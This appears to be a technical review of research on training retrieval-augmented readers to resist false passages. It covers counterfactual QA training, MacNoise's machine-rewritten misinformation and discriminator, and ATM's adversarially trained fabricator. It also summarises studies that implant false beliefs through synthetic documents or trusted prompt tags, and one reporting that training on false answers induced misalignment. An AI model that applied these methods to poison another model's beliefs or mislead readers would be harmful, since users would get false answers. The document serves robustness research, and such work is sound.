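Si, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Large Language Models to Maintain Contextual Faithfulness*, trained readers on 10,000 synthetic question-answer pairs using a method they call CANOE. They took subject-relation-object facts from Wikidata and had GPT-4o write a question and a passage around each. For the counterfactual pairs, they first replaced the object with a similar but false one, which became the target answer.

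They trained the reader with reinforcement learning. It writes several replies to each question, each with a long and a short answer, and training makes the higher-scoring replies more likely. A reply earns one point if its short answer matches the target exactly, another if the model still arrives at the target when given the long answer in place of the passage, and a third for the right format. Without the reward for long answers, readers began copying fragments of the passage when the task called for full sentences.

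The table gives the percentage of replies that contained the expected answer, before and after training. In ConFiQA and CNQ, the passages are counterfactual and the expected answer is the false one. FiQA is the version of ConFiQA with true passages.

| Model | ConFiQA (false passages) | CNQ (false passages) | FiQA (true passages) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 58.2 → 80.9 | 45.2 → 73.4 | 59.3 → 84.9 |
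| Qwen-2.5 7B | 61.0 → 75.2 | 68.2 → 76.4 | 68.4 → 83.5 |
| Qwen-2.5 14B | 47.3 → 87.4 | 64.3 → 84.2 | 61.4 → 88.5 |

The two columns for false passages also measure how much less the readers resisted false information after training. On ConFiQA, the share of questions on which the 14-billion-parameter reader gave the false answer rose from about half to nearly nine in ten. Some of those added false answers must have replaced replies that were neither true nor false, since scores on true passages rose as well. The training seems to have made the readers follow whatever passage they were given.

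The training did not remove the facts from memory. Si and colleagues found that trained readers did as well as untrained ones on a set of common-knowledge questions without passages. They also report that GPT-4o answered 96.3% of these questions correctly from memory but agreed with the passage only 47.5% of the time when it contradicted common knowledge. They count the disagreement as a failure of faithfulness, but for anyone trying to train skepticism it would be the desired behavior.

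The counterfactual pairs caused only part of the improvement. When Si and colleagues replaced them with the same number of factual pairs, the Llama reader's average score on short-answer tasks fell from 73.1 to 67.8, still well above the untrained model's 51.9.

Training a model to trust one kind of text can also make it less sceptical of nearby text. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes models trained to accept any statement placed inside a special tag in the system prompt, the instructions that come before a conversation. They held to a false fact in 47 to 55% of conversations, compared with 0.6% for the original model. The researchers also used a tool that measures, from a model's internal activity, how strongly the model registers a statement as false. In the trained models, that signal almost vanished for statements inside the tag. It also weakened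 for false statements elsewhere in the system prompt, which the models had not been trained to trust. Fine-tuning might, however, have changed the activity in a way that makes the tool less accurate.

If trainers take the passages that should get an answer from one dataset and those that should get a refusal from another, a reader can learn to recognise the dataset. *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* (2026) found this pattern, and also that giving the same question both a sufficient and an insufficient passage worked better in most cases. DisentQA already paired its examples in a similar way, building those for each question from the same original.

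### Which words carry the loss

Whether a model picks up false beliefs from training on thousands of false passages depends largely on which words it is trained to predict.

Most current models read the instruction, passages, question and answer as one string of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predict each token from the ones before it. The training loss, which training tries to make small, is

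L = − Σ m_t · log p(x_t | x_1, …, x_(t−1))

Here x_t is the token at position t, and m_t is 1 if that token counts toward the loss and 0 otherwise. In reader training, m_t is normally 1 for the answer and 0 elsewhere, so the model is not trained to predict the sentence that says Brazil borders Belarus. The passage affects the parameter updates only through its effect on the answer. T5 readers work the same way by design, because they read the passage with the encoder and make predictions only with the decoder.

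If the target is "Brazil" rather than "Ukraine", the falsehood is among the tokens used to compute the loss, and the reader could in principle memorise it as the answer to the question. To check for this, Li and colleagues asked their trained models the TriviaQA training questions without passages and counted how often they gave the counterfactual answer. The rate rose from 6.1% before training to 7.2% after for the smaller T5 model, and from 0.6% to 0.7% for the largest PaLM model. Copying from the passage is probably an easier way to lower the loss than memorising thousands of unrelated errors.

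By contrast, training a model to predict the text of false documents can make it adopt their claims. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) had a language model write 40,000 articles, textbook pages and similar documents supporting one false claim, such as that cakes should bake at 450°F (the usual figure is 350°F). They trained Llama 3.3 70B on these documents mixed with an equal amount of ordinary web text. The model went on to use the false claim in related tasks, and in most cases defended it when another model argued against it. Claims that contradicted basic science were less stable. It usually took 2,000 to 10,000 documents about a claim for the model to adopt it, whereas a swapped passage typically states its error once.

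Slocum and colleagues then replaced the documents with conversations in which an assistant repeated the false claim to a user. The implanted belief was weaker when they counted the loss only on the assistant's words, which is standard practice, but as strong as with documents when they counted it on both sides of the conversation. A retrieved passage normally sits on the user's side, so the result suggests that masking it from the loss offers some protection. The parallel is loose, though, because the assistant's replies stated the falsehood in both versions, and in the sample conversation they print, the user only asks for advice on baking temperatures.

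Training on false answers can do harm even when the loss covers only the answer tokens. *Misinformation Without Triggers* (2026) reports an experiment that trained two small models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, in this way on 800 false rows per fact. Both gave the false answer to all 55 test prompts, including 11 that supplied the truth. But the larger model rejected all 11 false statements when asked to judge them, and gave the true answer to 10 of 11 questions that asked for the fact in reverse. It had learned to give the false answer without adopting the belief more broadly. The researchers changed the loss, the number of repetitions and the overlap with the test prompts together, so the experiment can't show how much restricting the loss to the answer contributed.

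*Knowingly Wrong* (2026) reports that training a model to give false outcomes for recent news events, without ever acknowledging that they were false, induced misalignment, meaning behaviour at odds with what the developers want. The experiments used events for which the model strongly preferred the true outcome. Faithfulness training on counterfactuals also rewards answers that the model would otherwise reject, but it gives the model a passage that supports them. That may be enough to prevent the effect, but the two kinds of training are similar enough to justify testing for it.

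Training that teaches doubt can keep falsehoods out of the targets altogether. *Beyond Belief* (2026) trains a model to handle messages that ask it to act, for example by sending a payment or submitting a form. For all 249 items of machine-written misinformation, the target is to take no action and decline the request with the same fixed sentence. The loss is computed only on the reply. The researchers also wrote a genuine message to match each false one, requesting the same action, because a model trained only to refuse could meet its training objective by refusing everything.

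## Passages rewritten by a language model

Entity substitution leaves traces, and a reader trained on thousands of swapped passages may learn to spot those traces instead of learning to judge whether a passage is reliable. Hong and colleagues faced this problem with a reader they had trained to label each passage as altered or original. They responded by having a language model write the false passages, and called the resulting dataset MacNoise, short for machine-generated noise. They altered the same passages for the same questions with both methods, so the two can be compared directly.

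### A reader that labels its passages

Their reader is a Fusion-in-Decoder model (FiD), the design that Chen and colleagues tested with a hundred passages. It is built on a small T5 with 220 million parameters. T5 has an encoder, which turns a text into a list of vectors, one per token, and a decoder, which writes the answer while drawing on those vectors. FiD puts the question in front of each retrieved passage, runs the encoder on each of these texts separately, and joins the results end to end:

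H = [Encoder(q, d_1); Encoder(q, d_2); …; Encoder(q, d_M)]

M is the number of passages. The encoder's output for one passage can't depend on any of the others. The decoder uses all of H, so it is the first part of the model that can combine information from different passages.

Hong and colleagues attached a discriminator to the encoder. This single-layer network takes the encoder's output for one passage and returns the probability that the passage was altered. During training, the discriminator's errors change the encoder's parameters, which should lead the encoder to include information about alteration in its vectors. The decoder can then learn to give less weight to passages whose vectors indicate alteration. The discriminator's output doesn't remove any passages, and the decoder never receives it.

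The training loss has three parts. The answering loss is the usual one:

L_qa = −log p(y | H)

The target y is the correct answer, even when most passages in the context name a different one, so this is training in doubt. The classification loss trains the discriminator. Let s_m be the probability it gives that passage m is altered, and let t_m be 1 if the passage really is altered and 0 if not. Then

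L_bce = −(1/M) Σ [t_m log s_m + (1 − t_m) log(1 − s_m)]

A passage adds little to this sum when the discriminator is confident and right, and a lot when it is confident and wrong. Because the loss is an average over passages, it has a weakness when altered passages are rare. If one passage in seven is altered, a discriminator that calls everything original is right six times out of seven. The contrastive loss is meant to correct for this by comparing the altered passages with the originals around them:

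L_contra = −log [ Σ_altered exp(s) / Σ_all exp(s) ]

Suppose two passages out of five are altered. If the discriminator gives all five the same score, the fraction is 2/5 and the loss is 0.92. If it gives the altered passages a score of 1 and the others 0, the fraction rises to 0.64 and the loss falls to 0.44. If it reverses those scores, the loss is 1.62. Hong and colleagues simply add the three losses.

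Hong and colleagues also trained versions without some of the parts and tested them on 256 questions. Averaged over three levels of poisoning, exact match was 38.2 for the plain reader, 43.0 with the classification loss added, 42.6 with the contrastive loss added, and 44.3 with both. They report that combining the losses greatly improves results, but the combination beat classification alone by about three questions in 256, and its discriminator labelled passages no better. They trained each model only once, so a gap of that size could easily be chance.

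It is harder to tell how much of the gain comes from the discriminator, because the paper leaves unclear whether the plain reader also trained on altered passages. If it trained only on originals, some of the improvement may come from training on poisoned contexts with the correct answer as the target, which needs no discriminator.

### Results on swapped passages

For the first experiments, Hong and colleagues made false passages by corpus substitution. They trained the reader on Natural Questions with 50 retrieved passages per question and tested it with the top five. The test set contains the 1,830 questions for which they could alter at least one of those five passages.

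They also tested GPT-3.5 (text-davinci-003), which they could prompt but not train. They gave it the five passages with one of three prompts. The first told the model to answer from the passages and its own knowledge. The second warned that some passages might contain wrong information and told the model to name them and ignore them before answering. The third combined the warning with a list of suspect passages from FiD's discriminator. The table shows exact match on the test set by the share of passages altered.

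| Reader | Closed-book | 0% | 15% | 25% | 35% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FiD | 14.7 | 63.3 | 47.7 | 40.0 | 30.6 |
| FiD with discriminator | | 63.2 | 51.8 | 45.6 | 36.4 |
| GPT-3.5 | 36.8 | 53.2 | 45.0 | 37.8 | 24.2 |
| GPT-3.5, told to find altered passages | | 54.2 | 45.6 | 38.4 | 26.8 |
| GPT-3.5, given FiD's labels | | 56.3 | 49.2 | 41.6 | 28.6 |

The column headings understate the poisoning. The percentages count all five passages for each question, but only about half of the passages contained the answer, and a swap can alter only those. To reach the 35% level, Hong and colleagues altered each answer-bearing passage with a probability of 75%. Their counts imply that about 4,640 of the 9,150 test passages contained the answer and that they altered 3,471 of them. That left roughly 1,165 unaltered passages containing the answer for 1,830 questions, so at least 36% of the questions had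 no such passage.

On those questions, even a perfect discriminator would leave the reader with only its parametric knowledge, which is limited in a model of this size. The discriminator recovered 5.8 of the 32.7 points that the plain reader lost at 35%, and no discriminator could have recovered all of them.

GPT-3.5 has much more parametric knowledge, which makes its results at 35% look worse. It scored below its closed-book score of 36.8 with all three prompting methods, so even with the discriminator's help, it did worse with passages than without them.

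At the 25% level, the discriminator rarely flagged unaltered passages but missed about a third of the altered ones. Its precision was 95.8% and its recall was 64.8%. Out of 1,000 passages with 250 altered, it would correctly flag 162, wrongly flag 7, and miss 88.

High precision at this level of poisoning doesn't guarantee high precision on the web, where false passages may be much rarer. In the example, the discriminator wrongly flags 7 of 750 originals, or about 1%. If only 10 passages in 1,000 were altered and both error rates stayed the same, it would flag six or seven of the ten along with about nine originals. Its precision would then be about 41%.

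GPT-3.5 was far worse at the same task. On the 256-question development sample with 35% of passages altered, it found 49% of the altered passages with a precision of 42%. Tossing a coin for each passage would find 50% with a precision of 35%.

### The cost on clean passages

At 0% poisoning, the reader with the discriminator scored the same as the plain one. Hong, Kim and colleagues (2023) had reported a very different result in the first version of the work, *Discern and Answer*. There, the discriminator cut exact match on clean passages from 62.9 to 50.8 and raised it from 19.9 to 31.3 at the heaviest poisoning. That reader had learned to doubt passages fairly indiscriminately, and it lost about as much on clean passages as it gained on the most heavily poisoned ones.

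Hong and colleagues attribute the loss partly to the difficulty of learning two tasks at once and partly to the training's assumption that every context contains false passages. A reader trained this way will presumably look for false passages even in contexts that have none.

Besides the new contrastive loss, two later changes could explain the recovery. The first version, as printed, sums the classification loss over all M passages, while the final version averages it. With dozens of passages, the sum would give labelling far more weight relative to answering. The final version also trains a separate reader for each level of poisoning, altering 30%, 50% or 75% of the answer-bearing passages to match the tests at 15%, 25% and 35% respectively. The paper doesn't list a fourth setting for clean passages, so the top score at 0% may come from a different reader than the top score at 35%.

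This matters for anyone using the method, because they would have to choose one reader before knowing how many of its passages will be false. Hong and colleagues defend the matching by saying that one can sample the web to estimate how much of it is misleading, but elsewhere in the paper they call that proportion unknown and say it varies over time and between sources. A fairer test would train one reader and run it at all four levels, though the first version suggests that the clean score would then suffer.

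### Three faults of the swap

Hong and colleagues acknowledged in the first version of their paper that their swapped passages "may appear artificial". In the version published in 2024, they listed three faults of entity substitution.

Hong and colleagues call the first context mismatch. One passage in Natural Questions states that Roy Raymond and his wife Gaye Raymond founded Victoria's Secret. The swap changes the founders to Patrick Denham and his wife Gaye Raymond, but a later sentence still says that "Raymond" was embarrassed when buying lingerie for his wife, who is now the only Raymond in the passage. Hong and colleagues checked a sample of swapped passages by hand and found a mismatch in 27.5% of them.

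In one of their stranger examples, a passage about American football, the software replaced 1995 with another date from the dataset and produced "the between 1652 and 1674 Buffalo Bills season", which was the club's 36th. In another, about Canadian geography, it moved the country's southernmost point from Middle Island to Mid Glamorgan, a former county in Wales, but left the location in Lake Erie and the coordinates unchanged.

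The second fault is that a swap makes only one kind of false passage. It never produces a passage that negates the original claim or one that contains several competing answers.

The third fault is that a swap sometimes leaves the passage true. If the software replaces Samuel Clemens with Mark Twain, the passage is still true, because Mark Twain was his pen name. Longpre and colleagues made such alias swaps on purpose, but here they happen by accident and are labeled "altered". Training then penalizes the discriminator for treating a true passage as true. Hong and colleagues say this is unlikely.

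One of their examples has a related problem that they don't mention. The question is which actor plays Tobias on *NCIS*, and the listed answer is Joseph Peter Spano. The software found that full name once and replaced it with Jaeden Lieberher. It left "Joe Spano" in the title and the rest of the text, so the altered passage still says that Spano is best known for playing Tobias Fornell, and a careful reader could get the right answer from it.

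Hong and colleagues worry that such oddities will teach a model shortcuts. A model that has to distinguish swapped passages from originals can classify many of them correctly by looking for a man whose wife has the wrong surname, without checking who founded the company.

### How MacNoise rewrites a passage

For MacNoise, Hong and colleagues gave a language model the question, the passage and the correct answer, and asked it to play a novelist making up a story and rewrite the passage so that it gave a different answer. The new passage still had to answer the question, without changing any detail that the question mentions, and be about as long as the original. It also had to leave out the original answer or, if that was impossible, no longer support it. They suggested that the model do this by rewriting the passage, replacing the entity, or negating the sentence that contained the answer.

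In their conference slides, Hong and colleagues explain that the length rule was meant to keep a model from learning to rely less on long passages, since language models tend to write too much. The rule worked only in part, as rewritten passages still averaged 123 in length and swapped ones 106.

GPT-3.5-turbo wrote the training passages and GPT-4, then the strongest model available, wrote the test passages, so the discriminator was tested on passages from a stronger model than the one it trained against. Hong and colleagues limited the training passages to 20 per question to save money. They noticed that the quality of the output had drifted between building the Natural Questions part and the TriviaQA part because OpenAI had changed its models, so they added three good examples to the prompt to make the quality more consistent.

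They then sorted a sample of GPT-4's passages by hand into four kinds:

| Kind of rewriting | Share | What GPT-4 did in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Local revision | 45.2% | Victoria's Secret now has John and Gaye Thompson as founders, and the shopping trip is John's |
| Entity replacement with matching context | 24.0% | Canada's southernmost point is now "South Point Island" |
| Global revision | 21.9% | The account of the 1995 Buffalo Bills season becomes an account of the 2020 season |
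| Additional context | 8.9% | Michael Thomas Grant plays Tobias, and a new passage lists his other television work and musical talents |

Hong and colleagues found no mismatches in this sample, so by their own reading MacNoise avoids the first fault. They also report an "answer validity rate" of 91.8% for the rewritten passages and 100% for the swapped ones, which presumably means that about one in twelve rewritten passages still supported the original answer. If so, rewriting can produce an error similar to the accidental alias.

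The second fault partly remains. None of the four kinds is a denial, although the prompt offered negation as a strategy, and all four printed examples name a different person, place or date. Hong and colleagues also rewrote only passages that they could have altered by entity substitution. Like entity substitution, MacNoise therefore leaves out the training questions in Natural Questions whose answers are not named entities, which are about 35% of the total. Hong and colleagues did not ask the language model for false explanations or false advice, though it could have written them.

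Another hazard is that the rewritten passage may give the correct answer, as in the Buffalo Bills example. The question is when the Bills last won their division, and the dataset's answer is 1995. In GPT-4's version, the Bills won it in 2020 with a record of 13 wins and 3 losses, beat the Colts and the Ravens in the playoffs, and lost to the Kansas City Chiefs, all of which happened. The prompt asked for a different answer, which may be the right one if the correct answer has changed since the dataset was built. The passage keeps a few errors from the original, such as seven playoff appearances in eight seasons, but its answer to the question is more accurate. A reader gets credit for answering 1995 but not for answering 2020, so training passages like this one would reward rejecting a correct update.

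### Results on rewritten passages

The next table compares swapped and rewritten passages on the same 256 development questions from Natural Questions. The closed-book scores on these questions were 12.1 for FiD and 32.0 for GPT-3.5.

| Reader | False passages | 0% | 15% | 25% | 35% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FiD | Swapped | 62.5 | 44.5 | 41.8 | 28.1 |
| FiD | Rewritten | 62.5 | 50.8 | 39.1 | 28.5 |
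| FiD with discriminator | Swapped | 62.5 | 51.6 | 43.0 | 38.3 |
| FiD with discriminator | Rewritten | 62.5 | 52.0 | 41.4 | 30.1 |
| GPT-3.5 | Swapped | 50.4 | 40.2 | 31.3 | 22.7 |
| GPT-3.5 | Rewritten | 50.4 | 28.5 | 23.8 | 16.0 |
| GPT-3.5, given FiD's labels | Swapped | 51.2 | 42.2 | 34.0 | 27.3 |
| GPT-3.5, given FiD's labels | Rewritten | 51.2 | 37.1 | 30.1 | 21.5 |

Rewritten passages misled GPT-3.5 much more than swapped ones did. With 35% of passages altered, it scored 16.0 on rewritten passages and 22.7 on swapped ones. Rewritten passages pushed it below its closed-book score at the lowest poisoning level, while swapped passages did so only at 25%. Hong and colleagues take the drop as evidence that MacNoise is the harder benchmark.

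Rewritten passages were no harder than swapped ones for the plain FiD reader, though. It did better on them at 15%, slightly worse at 25%, and about the same at 35%. One possible reason is that GPT-3.5 knows enough to recognize that Mid Glamorgan doesn't belong in the middle of Lake Erie, so it can detect a swap more easily than a good rewrite. FiD answers only one question in eight from memory, so it may be less likely to notice such errors.

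The discriminator also helped FiD much less than it had on swapped passages, where it added about 10 points at the 35% poisoning level alone. With rewritten passages on Natural Questions, it added 1.2, 2.3 and 1.6 points at the three poisoning levels, or about 13 more correct answers in 768 attempts. The average gain was 1.3 points when the clean score is included.

The discriminator could still find the altered passages, so failed detection doesn't explain the result. On the rewritten passages at 35%, its precision was 96.3% and its recall 69.3%, as good as on swaps. The reader evidently learned to label rewritten passages correctly without learning much about keeping their claims out of its answers. Why the decoder made so little use of such a clear signal is not obvious, and Hong and colleagues don't discuss it.

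GPT-3.5 seems to have gained more from the labels (8.6, 6.3 and 5.5 points on the rewritten passages), but most of that gain doesn't need accurate labels. When asked to find the altered passages itself, GPT-3.5 did no better than chance (it found half of them, and its precision was close to their share of the total). Its scores still rose to 36.3, 28.5 and 19.5, and FiD's highly precise labels added only another 0.8 to 2.0 points. Perhaps the warning alone made GPT-3.5 rely more on what it already knew. Giving it deliberately random labels would be an easy way to test this.

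The discriminator helped more on TriviaQA than on Natural Questions, even though Hong and colleagues had trained it only on the latter. It raised FiD's score on rewritten passages from 35.9 to 48.1 at the 35% level, and by 5.6 points on average.

The likely cause is that more of the passages retrieved for TriviaQA contain the answer, about 68% of the top five compared with 48% for Natural Questions. By Hong and colleagues' counts, altering 35% of all passages leaves an average of 1.6 true passages containing the answer per TriviaQA question and 0.6 per Natural Questions question. Discounting a false passage helps only if the reader has a better source for the answer. The size of the gain therefore depends on the retriever and the question set as much as on the training, and a gain on one dataset is a poor guide to the gain on another.

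### Falsehood or fingerprints

Hong and colleagues also ran the TriviaQA test on swapped passages. The discriminator had learned only from swapped Natural Questions passages, yet it still improved the reader's answers. They drew a stronger conclusion from this test, presenting the result as proof that the discriminator "does not rely on shortcuts or memorization to distinguish perturbed documents".

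The test is evidence against memorization, because the discriminator can't have stored the TriviaQA questions, their answers or the particular substitutes, but it isn't evidence against shortcuts. The same program altered both sets in the same way, swapping the same types of entity into 100-word Wikipedia passages chosen by the same retriever. If a wife's mismatched surname reveals that a passage about a company was altered, the same cue will work in a passage about a film star. The same paper warns elsewhere that swapped passages risk teaching shortcuts and gives this as the reason for building MacNoise, which is hard to reconcile with this claim.

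The discriminator transferred only partly to a different set of questions. With 15% of passages altered, its precision was 93.6% on Natural Questions and 80.4% on TriviaQA. By calculation, it wrongly flagged about 0.7% of the original passages in Natural Questions and 2.6% in TriviaQA, a rate more than three times as high.

The discriminator judges each passage alone, so it can't detect that one passage disagrees with the other four. It has only the passage's text and the knowledge stored in the encoder, and FiD answers only about 12% of these questions from memory. Still, it catches around two in three of the altered passages and hardly ever flags an original. Part of the gap may be because recognition is easier than recall: a model that can't name the founder of Victoria's Secret may still detect that Patrick Denham doesn't belong there. But this seems unlikely to explain so many catches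 at such high precision, while traces of the swap in the text would easily explain them.

Rewriting removes the mismatched surnames but introduces other traces. The MacNoise prompt ends with a request for a passage "in a completely different style than the original document". Only the altered passages were rewritten, so style separates them from the true ones. Wikipedia passages cut at 100 words also often begin or end in the middle of a sentence. The original passage on Victoria's Secret stops at "Newsweek reported him looking back on the", while the rewritten one closes with a remark about the company's place in the American market. A discriminator could score well by flagging passages that end with a complete sentence.

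Switching from GPT-3.5-turbo to GPT-4 to write the passages gives some protection, because the discriminator can't rely on the style of one model. The protection is limited, since both models come from the same company and were given the same prompt.

Having a language model rewrite *true* passages under the same instructions, while keeping the correct answer in place, would settle much of this. If the discriminator flagged these passages too, it would be detecting the rewriting. Hong and colleagues report neither this control nor the equivalent one for swaps, which is to substitute an alias, changing the text but leaving it true.

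The closest thing they report is an experiment on transfer between the two kinds of false passage. They trained one discriminator on swapped passages, a second on rewritten passages and a third on both, and tested each on swapped and rewritten versions of the 256 Natural Questions items. The third discriminator handled both kinds. Hong and colleagues conclude that this "requires jointly training over the different perturbed document sets", and recommend that trainers collect both kinds of passage.

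This is sensible practical advice, but it counts against the idea that the discriminator had learned to recognise false claims. Both test sets altered the same passages for the same questions so that each named a wrong answer, but the falsehoods were produced in different ways. If the discriminator had judged the claims themselves, most of its skill should have transferred from one set to the other without extra training.

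If joint training really is necessary, each type of false passage probably taught the discriminator its own set of clues. Alternatively, rewritten passages may simply be harder than crude swaps. That would explain why a discriminator trained on swaps fails on rewritten passages, but not the reverse, and joint training would add nothing to training on rewritten passages alone. The experiment is weak evidence either way, because it used so few questions and only one training run per model. Hong and colleagues did not test the jointly trained discriminator on false passages made in a third way, such as pages people wrote to mislead.

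## Training the writer of false passages against the reader

The models that wrote the MacNoise passages had no feedback on whether the passages misled a reader. Zhu, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *ATM*, added that feedback by training two language models against each other. The fabricator (called the attacker in the paper) writes false passages for a question, and the reader has to answer correctly with those passages in its context. Training pushes the fabricator towards passages that give the reader the most trouble, and the reader trains on what the fabricator writes.

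ATM borrows from generative adversarial networks, an older method from image research in which one network produces fake pictures and another learns to tell them from real ones. But neither model in ATM has to label a passage as false. The target answer is always the correct one, so the reader is trained to doubt the passages it is given.

### One round, step by step

The fabricator is a Mistral model and the reader is Llama-2, both open chat models with 7 billion parameters. The fabricator starts with no special training. Before the adversarial rounds begin, the reader goes through ordinary tuning on Natural Questions, TriviaQA and a smaller set called WebQuestions, where it learns to give short answers from retrieved passages. At this stage, Zhu and colleagues also train it to answer from a single passage, to answer with no passage, and to pick out the passage that contains the answer.

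The fabricator receives a question and one high-ranking retrieved passage to imitate, and writes a passage on the same subject that contains false information. It does this several times for each question.

The next step scores every fabrication by the reader's perplexity, which measures how unlikely the reader finds a given text. Here the text is the correct answer a, made up of T tokens, and the reader sees only the question q and one fabricated passage d′:

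PPL = exp( −(1/T) Σ log p(a_t | a_1, …, a_(t−1), q, d′) )

The reader's perplexity on the correct answer is 1 divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities it gives to the answer's tokens. It is 1 when the reader is certain of every token, and it rises as the probabilities fall. Suppose the correct answer has three tokens. If the reader gives them probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 after reading one false passage, its perplexity is 1.4. If another false passage lowers them to 0.02, 0.5 and 0.4, the perplexity is 6.3, so the second passage counts as more misleading.

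For each question, Zhu and colleagues keep the fabrication with the highest perplexity and the one with the lowest, and discard the order of the rest. The two form a preference pair, an example of what the fabricator should write and an example of what it shouldn't. They train on these pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO), whose loss is

L = −log σ( β [ log(A(d_win) / A_ref(d_win)) − log(A(d_lose) / A_ref(d_lose)) ] )

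A(d) is the probability that the fabricator writes passage d, and A_ref(d) is the same probability for a frozen copy of the original fabricator. The number β is a fixed setting, and σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. Before the first update, the fabricator and its copy are identical, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is log 2, or about 0.69. The loss falls as the fabricator becomes more likely than its copy to write the winner and less likely to write the loser. The size of the gap in perplexity makes no difference, so a pair scoring 6.3 and 1.4 trains the fabricator in the same way as one scoring 6.3 and 6.2.

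In the last step, software adds the fabrications to the retrieved passages and shuffles the whole list. Zhu and colleagues shuffle because language models tend to neglect passages in the middle of a long context. It also stops the reader from learning that the fabrications always sit in the same place. The reader then trains on this loss:

L = −log p(a | q, D′) + α Σ_t KL( P_t(D) ‖ P_t(D′) )

D is the clean list that the retriever returned, and D′ is the attacked list. The first term is the usual one and rewards the correct answer on the attacked list. The second term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the reader's predicted probabilities on the attacked list are from those on the clean list at each token t of the answer. If the correct token has a probability of 0.8 on the clean list and 0.4 on the attacked list, with all other tokens lumped together, the divergence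 is about 0.33. If the fabrications don't change the reader's predictions, it is zero. Zhu and colleagues set the weight α at 0.2, so in this example the second term adds 0.07 to a first term of 0.92.

In each round of their published algorithm, the reader trains on passages written before the fabricator's update for that round. In the first round, the reader therefore trains on passages from an untrained fabricator, much as it would with MacNoise. The passages reflect the reader's own weaknesses only from the second round on.

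### How much of the gain is adversarial

In the tests, Zhu and colleagues gave the reader ten passages per question: the five highest-ranked from Wikipedia and five false ones written by Mixtral-8x7B, a larger model from the same company as the fabricator used in training. The table gives exact-match scores, with a more lenient score in brackets that accepts any reply containing the reference answer.

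| Reader | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | WebQuestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B, untuned | 23.6 (33.2) | 29.6 (56.5) | 8.5 (38.3) |
| After ordinary tuning | 46.3 (49.7) | 57.8 (66.6) | 44.9 (46.8) |
| After round 1 | 49.5 (53.1) | 57.8 (66.7) | 46.5 (47.6) |
| After round 2 | 54.2 (57.7) | 59.8 (69.3) | 47.3 (48.9) |
| After round 3 | 53.7 (56.1) | 58.2 (67.9) | 47.4 (48.5) |

On Natural Questions, the reader's exact-match score rose about 31 points, 23 from ordinary tuning and 8 from the adversarial rounds. Part of the gain from ordinary tuning came from a change in answer format, because an untuned chat model tends to answer in full sentences, which exact match marks wrong. On TriviaQA, the untuned reader's replies contained the correct answer 56.5% of the time but matched it exactly only 29.6% of the time. Under a lenient score that accepts any reply containing the correct answer,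 ordinary tuning added 16.5 points on Natural Questions and the adversarial rounds still added 8.

The adversarial gain was much smaller on the other two sets, about 2 points each. Zhu and colleagues report that ATM outperformed all four rival readers, but their own figures include an exception on TriviaQA, where RAAT, a reader of the same size that trains on several kinds of defective passage, had an exact match of 60.6. They give no closed-book scores, so we can't compare how well each reader did with passages and without them.

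Zhu and colleagues varied the weight α, and the resulting exact match scores on Natural Questions help explain the 8-point difference. All the runs start from the ordinarily tuned reader, which scores 46.3.

| Weight of the divergence term | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47.2 | 46.9 | 48.1 |
| 0.1 | 51.0 | 53.4 | 53.0 |
| 0.2 | 49.5 | 54.2 | 53.7 |
| 0.5 | 45.5 | 44.4 | 41.7 |

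When the weight on the divergence term is zero, the reader still trains on fabricated passages with the correct answer as its target, but it gains less than 2 points in three rounds. Most of the improvement therefore depends on the divergence term. Other recipes that have pairs of clean and poisoned contexts could add this term too, even without a trained fabricator. The weight has to be small, though, because at 0.5 the reader scored lower than it had at the start. One possible reason is that the term rewards agreement, which a reader can also reach by doing worse on the clean list.

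Zhu and colleagues didn't run the experiment that would test ATM's central idea, which is to keep the divergence term but use a fabricator that never learns. It is therefore unclear whether the second round helped because the fabricator had become better at misleading the reader or because the reader had another round of training. They did test the components of the first round separately, using F1, a score that gives partial credit for overlapping words. On Natural Questions, the full method scored 58.9, compared with 56.7 without shuffling and 54.4 without fabrications. The reader had scored 55.7 before the round began, so shuffling alone did not help.

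### A different fabricator at test time

A reader that has only learned the habits of one writer should do worse when another writer takes over. Zhu and colleagues tested this by having two other models write the five false passages, first Mixtral-8x22B, a larger relative of the default, and then Llama-3-70B, which comes from a different company. These are the exact match scores on Natural Questions:

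| Reader | Mixtral-8x7B | Mixtral-8x22B | Llama-3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B, untuned | 23.6 | 26.8 | 29.0 |
| After ordinary tuning | 46.3 | 48.0 | 41.4 |
| After round 2 | 54.2 | 52.8 | 44.1 |
| After round 3 | 53.7 | 54.3 | 46.3 |
| RetRobust (13B) | 47.3 | 53.5 | 49.1 |

The reader from round 2 lost 10 points when Llama-3-70B replaced the default writer. Its lead over the ordinarily tuned reader shrank from 8 points to 5 and then to 3, as one would expect if some of its skill were specific to text from the Mistral family.

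RetRobust, a reader trained on relevant and irrelevant passages but no fabricated ones, outperformed ATM's round 2 reader with both replacement writers and its round 3 reader with Llama-3-70B. This is weak evidence against ATM because RetRobust has 13 billion parameters to ATM's 7 billion, and a larger model remembers more and reads better. Zhu and colleagues call ATM's result with Llama-3-70B comparable, which understates a gap of 2.8 to 5 points.

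On TriviaQA, the lead of round 2 over ordinary tuning grew from 2.0 points with passages from Mixtral-8x7B to 2.7 with Mixtral-8x22B and 5.1 with Llama-3-70B, and ATM beat RetRobust with all three. On WebQuestions, the leads were 2.4, 0.6 and 1.5, in the same order. The untuned reader did best against Llama-3-70B on Natural Questions, so that model's passages aren't harder for every reader. The three question sets show that the adversarial training carries over to a new machine writer to some extent, but the amount varies a good deal and can't be predicted from the default test.

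Changing the writer between training and testing is easy, and some later studies do it from the start. *Beyond Semantic Relevance* (2026), which trains retrieval systems to cope with misleading questions, uses Qwen-3-32B to write the training distortions and GPT-4o to write the test ones, to prevent leakage from one to the other. Like the switch of writer in MacNoise, this guards against learning a single model's style but doesn't test whether a reader would cope with false text written by people.

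### Unfamiliar questions, clean passages and newer readers

Zhu and colleagues also tested ATM on PopQA, which they had kept out of training. Exact match was 34.1 after ordinary tuning, 42.1 after round 1, 37.6 after round 2 and 40.2 after round 3. The round 2 reader, which had scored highest on Natural Questions, was slightly behind RetRobust (37.7) and REAR (38.8), a 7-billion-parameter reader that ranks its passages before answering and did badly on the other sets.

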